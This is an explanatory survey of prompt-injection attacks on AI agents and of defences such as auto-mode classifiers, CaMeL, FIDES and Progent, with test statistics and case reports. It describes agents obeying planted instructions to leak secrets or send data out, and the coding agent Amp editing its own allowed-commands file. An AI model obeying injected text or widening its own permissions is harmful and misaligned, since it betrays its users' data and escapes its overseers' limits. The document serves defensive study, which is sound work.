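Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

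The gain on unseen attacks is encouraging, because a classifier that had only learned Apollo's examples would not have improved there. The new misses support the warning in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* that improving a classifier can reintroduce old vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't describe a further round in which Apollo studied the strengthened classifier and looked for new ways to evade it.

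Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against injection attacks. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and all 720 attempts failed. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or theft of sensitive data.

| Agent | Permission checks | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
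| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Off | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 19.03% |

With the checks off, attacks on Claude Code failed 99.91% of the time. If that average covers the same three models, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. The models left auto mode almost nothing to catch, so the zeros are mainly evidence about the models. In Codex, more attacks succeeded without the automatic reviewer, and the reviewer prevented about 70% of them.

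The comparison between the two products has some weaknesses. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the models tested faced attacks made for it. The testers gave both products the same browser tools and left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

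### What zero in 720 can show

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in 720 attempts is (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.42%

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts. But Trajectory Labs didn't try 720 different attacks. If a model ignores a planted instruction once, it will probably ignore it the next nine times. In the extreme case, all ten runs of a scenario always turn out the same way, and the test contains only 72 observations:

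p = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%

The right figure lies somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. The test is equivalent to about 720 ÷ (1 + 9ρ) independent attempts. If ρ is 0.5, that is about 131 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 2.3%.

Results from a similar test suggest that successes cluster strongly. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, which describes its tests of Claude Fable 5.1, reports ten attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios with the safeguards off. The 29 successes came from only 10 scenarios, whereas a random spread would have covered about 26. The bound nearer 4% is therefore the safer one to remember.

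Both bounds apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test. Attackers choose their attacks deliberately and have good reason to look for ones unlike those. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that, before the end of August, an outside researcher had reported attack success rates of 60% to 80% against auto mode in small samples.

### Six thousand emails

In a public experiment, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an agent an email address and a file of secrets, and invited strangers to make it reveal them. Willison (2026) reported in June that nobody had succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of security instructions, so the experiment mainly tested the model.

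All 6,000 attempts failed, but they were far from independent, so they don't establish the success rate below 0.05% that the usual calculation would give. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that the first 4,000 emails came from 1,600 senders. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began skipping messages as likely injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. The purchasing manager's assistant would receive one malicious email among hundreds of honest ones, with no such warning. It would also have to act on some of its mail, whereas this agent could distrust every message without failing at its task.

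Most of the senders tried a single message instead of building up an exchange. Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once.

Opus 4.6 did much worse in tests where it worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking, according to figures from the model's system card reported by VentureBeat. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker's success rate reached 78.6% over 200 attempts. With safeguards on, the rate over 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. Willison concluded from the email challenge that training has made injection much harder, but he still wouldn't use an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

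### A stronger attacker

System cards are the main public source of injection rates for new models, and some contain little. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link the model to outside services, and used attacks the company already knew. Anthropic's recent cards have separate results for coding, browsing and other kinds of work.

One of their tests grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with staff from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. For the September card, Gray Swan selected 1,804 of the submitted attacks, favouring those that worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1,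 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. For most of the others, the chance was between 24% and 53%.

These numbers change quickly. In Anthropic's July card, the figure for Opus 5 was 2.0%. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the results had begun to include cases in which an older model answers in place of the new one. Gray Swan also found that some runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. In tests on a graphical interface, the published rate for Opus 5 without thinking then rose from 0.39% to 3.57%, though including the older model may explain some of the increase.

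The most informative results come from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to write injections. The company trained it on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 with thinking on, it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and the rate on the same 40 scenarios rose to 90.93%. The model hadn't changed. These are the stronger version's results against models with thinking on:

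| Model | Without probes | With probes | Scenarios broken despite probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the probes that scan incoming text stopped four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That is a large benefit from one layer, but an attacker with 200 attempts still broke every scenario at least once. Anthropic calls these conditions highly permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with every attempt. This objection is fair for a company's private agent but weaker for a product that an attacker can buy and practise on.

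Without the probes, Sonnet 5 was almost five times as resistant as Opus 5, but with them the two were nearly level. This is probably because the probes also missed most of the attacks that beat Sonnet 5. Multiplying the two layers' separate failure rates would have predicted a far better result for Sonnet 5.

A safeguard against one danger can also increase exposure to another. One of Fable 5.1's safeguards, meant to stop people from using it for hacking, passes suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, it passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but those requests may have contained easier attacks, so the new model isn't necessarily immune. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

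The July card's browser tests are the clearest sign that auto mode adds protection of its own. With no safeguards, attacks succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios on Mythos 5 and in 81 on Opus 4.8. With auto mode on, those counts fell to zero and one. Unlike in Trajectory Labs' test, there were many otherwise successful attacks for the layers to block. If only those 71 scenarios count as the sample for Mythos 5, the 95% upper bound on the share of otherwise successful attacks that get past auto mode is about 4%.

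The September card reports similar results for newer models. According to the card, the browser attacks came from tests against Opus 4.7. The stronger Shade attacker was tested only against the probes, not against the action classifier. Neither card includes a test of the complete auto mode against an attacker trained to get past it.

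## Experiments with agents designed to resist injection

An attacker who keeps revising a malicious email will usually find a version that the classifiers let through and the model obeys. Some researchers therefore assume that the model will be compromised, and design the software around it to limit what the attacker can do with it. They then measure how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete. Two such agents have stopped every attack in a standard test, but failed at many of the ordinary tasks.

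### Two models and a controller

Most of these designs grew out of Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which splits the assistant into a privileged model that holds the tools and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them, runs the tools and moves data.

Suppose the purchasing manager asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1` without showing the privileged model the contents. The privileged model then asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller pastes the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. The privileged model outputs "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2", and the controller replaces `$VAR2` with the summary on the manager's screen.

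The privileged model has handled only names. The white text may take over the quarantined model and ruin the summary, but that model cannot open or send a file. Willison allowed an answer to pass directly to the privileged model only if it was a choice from a fixed set of categories, which the controller can check. The date field in the split mail assistant works the same way.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It complicates the software, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also use the summary to deceive the manager, for example by telling her to paste a block of scrambled text into a website to get a funny picture, when the block contains her mail.

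### Six patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) list the dual-model design as one of six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can follow this rule reliably with current language models, so each pattern limits the tasks an agent can do.

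| Pattern | How it works | What an injection cannot do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Reach the model through a tool's result | Using anything the action returns |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | Add a tool call | Changing the plan after reading |
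| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Affect how the agent treats other documents | Passing free text to the model that acts |
| Dual-model | One model reads and another acts, using only variable names | Reach the model that has tools | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on untrusted data | Change the program | Steps the program did not foresee |
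| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Carry over from the prompt into the answer | Answers that depend on the prompt's wording |

The map-reduce design suits an agent that collects this month's invoices and mails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. Malicious instructions in a file can cause that file to be included, but the attacker could have achieved the same result with an ordinary invoice.

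Context minimisation protects against instructions injected by the user or contained in text the user has pasted in. If a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to offer an enormous discount, the software turns the request into a database query, discards the customer's words and lets the model write its reply from the query's results.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also examined ten applications. They found three design patterns suitable for a mail and calendar assistant (plan-then-execute, dual-model and code-then-execute), but only the dual-model pattern for an agent that writes software.

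### CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out a flaw in the dual-model design when they published their own system, CaMeL. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return her own address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model followed the correct plan.

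In CaMeL, the privileged model works from the user's request alone and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. For the manager's question about her delivery, the program might look like this:

```python
email = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
date = ask_quarantined("What is the delivery date?", email, output=Date)
show_user(date)
```

The supplier's white text enters the program on the first line, as part of the value `email`. The second line passes it to a model, which may follow the instructions in it completely but can return only a date. No line opens the bids or sends a message, and the white text cannot add one because the privileged model finished writing the program before the software fetched the email.

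A different request brings back the flaw. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send her purchase order to the accounts address in the supplier's email:

```python
email = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the accounts address", email, output=EmailAddress)
order = open_file("purchase_order.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=order)
```

The restricted output is no help here, because the attacker's address is a perfectly valid one. CaMeL relies instead on its interpreter, the software that runs the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, explains, the interpreter stores each extracted value with tags and checks them against a policy when the program calls a tool. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it. (CaMeL calls them capabilities, although Hardy's capabilities were tickets for gaining access.)

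The interpreter computed `address` from `email`, so it treats the address as coming from the supplier's email. A sensible policy would allow `send_email` only if the recipient is on a list of known addresses or the manager typed the address. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the software would stop and ask the manager.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an ordinary sandbox permits any outgoing mail, a planted instruction can still send secrets out in a plausible email. CaMeL can block that email based on where its recipient or contents came from. The paper also warns that even restricted Python has features that make it hard to prove in advance where data will go, such as errors that change which line runs next.

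CaMeL also helps with privacy. The privileged model never receives the manager's mail, so the company that runs it doesn't either. Reading an email is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on her own computer.

### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by source or secrecy and uses the labels to block forbidden flows. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that applies the method to an agent that chooses each step as it goes instead of writing its whole program first.

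In FIDES every piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read it. When a model or a tool produces *z* from *x* and *y*, the software combines their labels:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔, called a join, combines two labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. If either input is untrusted, so is the result, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. For example, if the manager and the finance director may read the bids, and the manager and the supplier may read the email, only the manager may read a text that draws on both.

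The software checks these labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows data to go only to people listed as its readers.

Suppose a model has read the white text and requests a message to the attacker with the bids attached. The request has an untrusted label, so it fails the first policy. It also fails the second, because the attacker isn't one of the bids' readers. Even with no attacker involved, the second policy would stop the model from sending the bids to someone who isn't one of their readers because it had misread the manager's request.

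A language model mixes everything in its input, so the software has to assume that the output depends on all of it. After the agent reads one stranger's email, the software has to treat every later action as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result label explosion, in which the labels spread until everything has all of them and they no longer distinguish anything.

Costa and colleagues measured how much this matters on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals in four simulated settings: an office, a travel service, a bank and the workplace chat program Slack. These are their results with GPT-4o:

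| Agent | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Adding labels and policies to an ordinary agent stopped the attacks but made it perform badly on banking and Slack tasks. FIDES recovers some of that performance by putting untrusted results into variables, as Willison's controller does, but only where showing them to the model would make its label stricter. The policies are still necessary because the model can choose to open the variables and continue as normal. Without the policies, 21 attacks succeeded.

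FIDES can also ask a quarantined model for an answer in a restricted form and record that form in the label. If the manager wants meetings requested by email added to her calendar, the planning model needs only a yes or no about whether an email requests one. That answer carries one bit of information, so a policy can accept it where it would reject free text. Another query then puts the meeting's details into a variable, which goes to the calendar without passing through the planning model. An attacker could create a bogus meeting this way but could not make the agent call a different tool. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

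FIDES reportedly completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent working under the same policies. Average task completion over the four settings fell from 84% with the unprotected agent to 50% with FIDES.

The zeros leave out attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successful, three on FIDES with its policies on and 20 on the ordinary agent with policies. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and discounted them. In some, the software had blocked the action. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message that contained no link and leaked no secret, or the attack had only changed some text. Zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies. This is still a stronger result than a zero from a classifier, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the email.

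### Rules for tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and puts a checker between it and its tools. The checker applies least privilege by refusing any call that its list of rules about tools and their arguments does not allow. For the manager's question, the list might contain a single rule that allows `read_email` when the sender is the supplier. The white text can make the model try to open the bids, but the checker refuses the call because no rule allows opening files.

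A model writes these rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. But some requests don't reveal which tools the agent will need. If the manager asks it to do the jobs on a colleague's list, nobody can choose the tools until the agent has read the list. Progent therefore lets the model propose new rules after a tool returns a result, by which point the model may have read an attacker's text.

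To keep that safe, Progent compares the old policy with the new one using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The software adopts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. Any other change needs approval, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals. If the agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model can narrow a rule for sending Slack messages to that one recipient without approval. If a planted instruction leads the model to propose a rule for sending email, the solver reports an expansion and somebody has to approve or reject it.

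With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left task completion about the same. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The attacks that still succeeded on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. This makes the results more impressive in one way, but the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to them. The 1.0% rate mainly reflects how well the model wrote its rules. The first policy alone, which the model wrote before it could read any hostile text, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to check.

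### Turning a request into a policy

Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists this among the system's limitations, and adds that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver protects against such loosening only if someone is prepared to refuse updates that expand the agent's permissions.

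Suppose the manager writes, "Sort out the delivery problem with this supplier." A model might reasonably allow messages to anyone at the supplier's company, with attachments from the purchasing folder. But the bid comparison is also in that folder, so if the supplier requests it in white text, the agent can send it to him without breaking a rule.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that a correct policy would allow the same actions as the user's request in every situation the agent could reach. Someone would first have to define words such as "sensitive", and even then any automatic comparison between the request and the policy would be probabilistic. Researchers would therefore need a way to limit how far the two can differ, including when the user adds to her request halfway through. The paper finds that existing systems mostly have a model translate the request into a policy and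 don't check the result.

People can write the policies instead, and CaMeL's developers acknowledge that its users must write and maintain them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits that he has trouble thinking such policies through. Fixed rules for a narrow job are much easier to write. For example, a company can list the suppliers who may receive purchase orders once and use that list for every request.

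### The cost in finished tasks

Accounts differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In *Twin Agent*'s tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, no attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 30.9% of tasks, against 61.9% for an unprotected agent. These tests allowed the privileged model three attempts instead of ten to save computing time, but that explains little of the gap, since *Twin Agent* puts the original result at about 35%.

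The choice of model probably matters more. CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program for data it cannot see, which is hard for a small model. Costa and colleagues found a similar problem with FIDES, where GPT-4o confused variable names and opened data it didn't need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the share of travel tasks completed under the policies rose from 41% to 68%. Today's models are far better than either, so this part of the performance loss should already be smaller than these figures suggest.

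Better models will still fail the tasks that the policies forbid. In many of the banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocked the resulting payments as its designers intended. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. It does in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks.

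A group at Microsoft that includes several of FIDES's developers objects to the usual way of measuring the cost. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the figures for protected agents count only tasks that the agent finishes without human help. The figures for unprotected agents ignore all the approvals that a real product would demand. They propose counting both in the same way:

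TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) ÷ (all tasks)

An approval here means that a person has to allow an action that the policy does not. The published figures for FIDES are TCR@0, meaning task completion with no approvals, while those for unprotected agents assume unlimited approvals. Even simple labelling needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals on AgentDojo without completing fewer tasks, because the labels showed which actions were safe to run without approval.

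This argument is persuasive to a company that would otherwise make its staff approve every important action, but less so to one that would use a classifier such as auto mode, which rarely interrupts anyone. The classifier offers no guarantee, but the user gets more work done.

Fewer figures are available for token use. Each question to FIDES's quarantined model adds a turn, which slows the agent and uses more tokens. Costa and colleagues had not tried to optimise this. Progent needs a model to write the first policy, decide after a tool call whether the policy might need changing, and write any new version.

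### Attempts to recover the lost usefulness

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES to try to reduce the number of approvals. FIDES doesn't give its planning model the policies, so the model often breaks them needlessly. Prudentia tells the model which tools are restricted and what label its context has. Before the model opens an untrusted variable, it has to explain why and list the tool calls that will follow.

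Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes the data's label to trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. It needed no approvals on a second benchmark, WASP, whose tasks never require a plan based on untrusted data.

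Twin Agent gives up some of the separation instead. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted text but cannot perform privileged actions. A Safe Agent performs those actions but receives information about the text only through hints of at most 100 or 200 characters. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so each hint only needs to supply the information missing for the next step. A detector scans every hint for injections.

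The researchers planted attacks in bug reports from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs for agents to fix. An unprotected agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97% of the attacks. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% and carried out none of the attacks. A version without hints fixed nothing, because the agent that could edit the code had no information about what was wrong with it. On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks and 0.1% of attacks succeeded, but its completion rate on the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. On SWE-bench, Twin Agent cost about twice as much per task as the unprotected agent.

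This security depends on short injections rarely working against recent models. An instruction to send the bid comparison to a particular address fits easily into 100 characters, so the limit alone does not exclude it. The researchers tested this with an adaptive attack, optimising malicious hints against the Safe Agent and planting text that told the Explore Agent to copy them. In a separate test, the Explore Agent copied them every time. In the full test, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all tasks.

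When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded. That suggests the earlier successes were partly luck, but an attacker who can file many bug reports gets many chances to succeed. Twin Agent has no formal guarantee and is best thought of as a probabilistic defence that tightly limits what the attacker can write.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to redesign because they choose each action after looking at a new screenshot, whereas CaMeL's planner must not see the screen at all. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each screen state it anticipates. A separate model looks at the screen and determines which branch applies. Because the plan is already written, an injected instruction cannot add a step to it.

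A hostile page can still influence which steps of its plan an agent follows. If the plan includes a branch for handling an error message, the page can display a fake error to make the agent take that branch. Foerster and colleagues call this Branch Steering and show that it can send an agent to a malicious website. It resembles return-oriented programming, in which attackers also use only instructions already in the program.

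*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tests a version of CaMeL whose plans can use only a fixed set of functions, such as one that finds a button and returns its position. It also develops a different approach, which masks the regions of the screen that may contain an injection. The agent can then look at the rest of the screen as it works, provided someone has correctly identified the regions strangers can write to.

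*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines a further difficulty that arises when several agents work together. CaMeL trusts the user's request. If the "user" is another agent that has copied text from a database record an attacker could edit, the planning model may treat the attacker's words as instructions.

### What the guarantees leave out

CaMeL and FIDES can guarantee which actions an agent takes, but not that the content of an allowed action is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add another message, but it can rewrite the schedule. A stricter policy could also require trusted content, but the assistant could then not pass on anything from a stranger's email.

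Attackers can also exploit choices that the user delegated to the agent. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade an agent to prefer one legitimate hotel over another, and removed two of these from their AgentDojo tests. They argue that someone who controls the hotel's description could simply change it, and that a person would be fooled too. That is true, but a company that lets an agent choose its suppliers might care about this attack more than any other.

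Secrets can leak without the agent copying them. Suppose the manager tells her assistant to ask a supplier for a new quote if his bid isn't the lowest. The message contains no figures from the bids, but the supplier learns from it that someone bid less. FIDES's guarantee covers the data in a message, but not what an observer can infer from the fact that the agent sent it. It also excludes clues such as timing and the size of network packets. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would cover inferences from the agent's choices, but it would in effect ban almost any publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret.

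The labels may be wrong. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, though any of them might have shared it more widely. They also mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a classifier found no injection in it, but warn that relying on such judgements can weaken the guarantee. An injection that got past the classifier would then be treated as trusted.

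When a policy cannot settle a case, these systems usually ask a person, who may be tired or in a hurry. Willison points to Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged. Endorsement reduces the number of questions but makes each answer matter more. If the purchasing manager endorses the supplier's email, she also endorses the white text she cannot see, and the assistant can then act on all of it without asking again. The software could at least show her the plain text that the model will receive.

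Finally, open-ended requests, such as doing whatever the supplier's attachment asks, remain a problem. CaMeL's planner can prepare a branch for each request it predicts, such as confirming a date or returning a signed form, but the assistant will fail at any other request. The manager can instead read the attachment herself and tell the assistant which parts to carry out.

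## Case reports: what failed in deployed agents

Researchers tested CaMeL and FIDES in simulated offices and banks. Deployed agents have also failed, and researchers and companies have published accounts of how. In each case, one can ask which layer of defence failed and whether a different design would have prevented the failure.

### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on agents and related tools and marks which of five security principles each attack violated. Two of the principles are least privilege and complete mediation. A third, tamper resistance, means that an agent cannot alter the software and settings that restrict it. The fourth, the human weak link, means that a design has to allow for people approving things they don't understand and setting rules wrongly. The fifth, secure information flow, means that secrets don't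 reach places where they don't belong, though the paper also applies it to strangers' instructions that reach an agent's tools.

The paper marks a violation of secure information flow in all eleven cases, so the last column lists only the others.

| Attack | What happened | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | A hidden instruction made it search private data and put the results in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
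| Devin, exposed ports | A web page made it put its whole file system online | Least privilege |
| Devin, leaked secrets | A planted instruction made it send out passwords and keys | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory ("SpAIware") | A planted memory sent the user's later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | It edited its own settings so that new commands could run | Tamper resistance |
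| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that the user's terminal carried out | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | It copied personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Human weak link |
| Cursor ("AgentFlayer") | A ticket in a project tracker made it leak secrets | Least privilege |
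| Claude Code | It leaked secrets through `ping` | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page persuaded an agent to paste a command into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

Least privilege comes second with six violations, followed by complete mediation with three, and tamper resistance and the human weak link with two each. These counts come from the paper's table, which differs from its written accounts in three cases. Counting from the text gives seven violations for least privilege, four for complete mediation, three for tamper resistance and one for the human weak link.

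Finding insecure flows in all eleven cases is unsurprising, because the paper counts any action influenced by a stranger's text as one, and nearly any successful prompt injection would qualify. The violations of least privilege are more useful to an engineer because each involves a particular permission that she could remove. Devin, an agent that writes software, had a testing tool that could open any of its network ports to the public, including one that served all its files. The paper suggests limiting the tool to a range of ports that nobody can change from inside the sandbox.

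Amp, a coding agent, is the clearest case where a different design would have prevented the failure. It could edit the file listing the commands it was allowed to run without approval. If the software had made that file read-only for the agent, no planted text could have made the agent change it.

ChatGPT Operator is a much harder case because it browsed the web with the user's logins and had to move between sites to do its job. The paper rejects asking users to confirm every page, since they may lack the patience or expertise, and describes suitable sandboxing or information-flow control for models as an open problem. The table is therefore better evidence that these products broke established principles than that anyone knew how to follow them.

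The Copilot attack in the table dates from 2024. When a user asked for a summary of a malicious message, the answer included a harmless-looking link with her private data in invisible characters. Clicking it sent the data to the attacker. EchoLeak, the flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out files, followed in 2025. In July 2026 Willison described an attack Håkon Måløy had found in Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in a source document changed the text Copilot was drafting and could also copy themselves into it, so the new document could infect the next one. Måløy had given Microsoft 144 days to prepare a fix, but Willison knew of no mitigation that covered the whole class of attack.

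Fixing one of these flaws would not have prevented the next. Each time, Copilot read a stranger's text while it had access to its user's mail or documents. The 2024 attack might have failed if the software had removed links from any answer based on outside mail, but removing links would not have stopped the Word attack, which didn't need one.

### Needless authority

Some agents fail because they have a power that their job does not require. In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts mainly by making requests to Meta's AI assistant for locked-out users. According to Krebs on Security (2026), an attacker would tell the assistant to link somebody else's account to a new email address, and the assistant would send a password reset code to that address. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. The breach began on 17 April,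 and Meta discovered it on 31 May.

Willison thought this barely qualified as prompt injection, since nobody had to hide an instruction or trick the model into misreading its source. He blamed the decision to let a support bot hand over an account in one step. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, instead says that the assistant "worked properly" but a bug in separate code kept the system from checking whether the new address matched the one on the account.

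Both explanations lead to the same repair, which is to have ordinary code compare the two addresses. With that check, the reset link would have gone to the owner whatever the attacker told the assistant. The rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it reads would also have blocked the attack, because someone who has not logged in has no right to change an account's address.

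But honest users sometimes lose access to their old email, so Meta needs some way to accept a new address. The assistant could collect the evidence for such a request without being able to grant it.

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, did protect accounts. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the attack affected only accounts without it. According to Meta's letter, an attacker could reset the password on a protected account but still could not log in. The login failed because neither the attacker nor the assistant had the second proof. This fits NIST's description of defence in depth, which combines different kinds of barriers.

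In December 2025 the developers of the coding tool Cline added an agent to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the software inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. The agent could also run shell commands, which sorting issues does not require. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) admits that this combination amounted to giving every GitHub user shell access.

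As precautions, the developers had let the agent read the code but not change it, and had given the credentials for publishing new versions to a separate automated process that ran nightly. But the agent and the release process used the same cache, a store of downloaded files that saves time on later runs. Someone who controlled the agent could replace files in the cache, and the release process would then run them with access to the publishing credentials. The security researcher Adnan Khan adds in *Clinejection* (2026) that the nightly credentials could also publish the main product.

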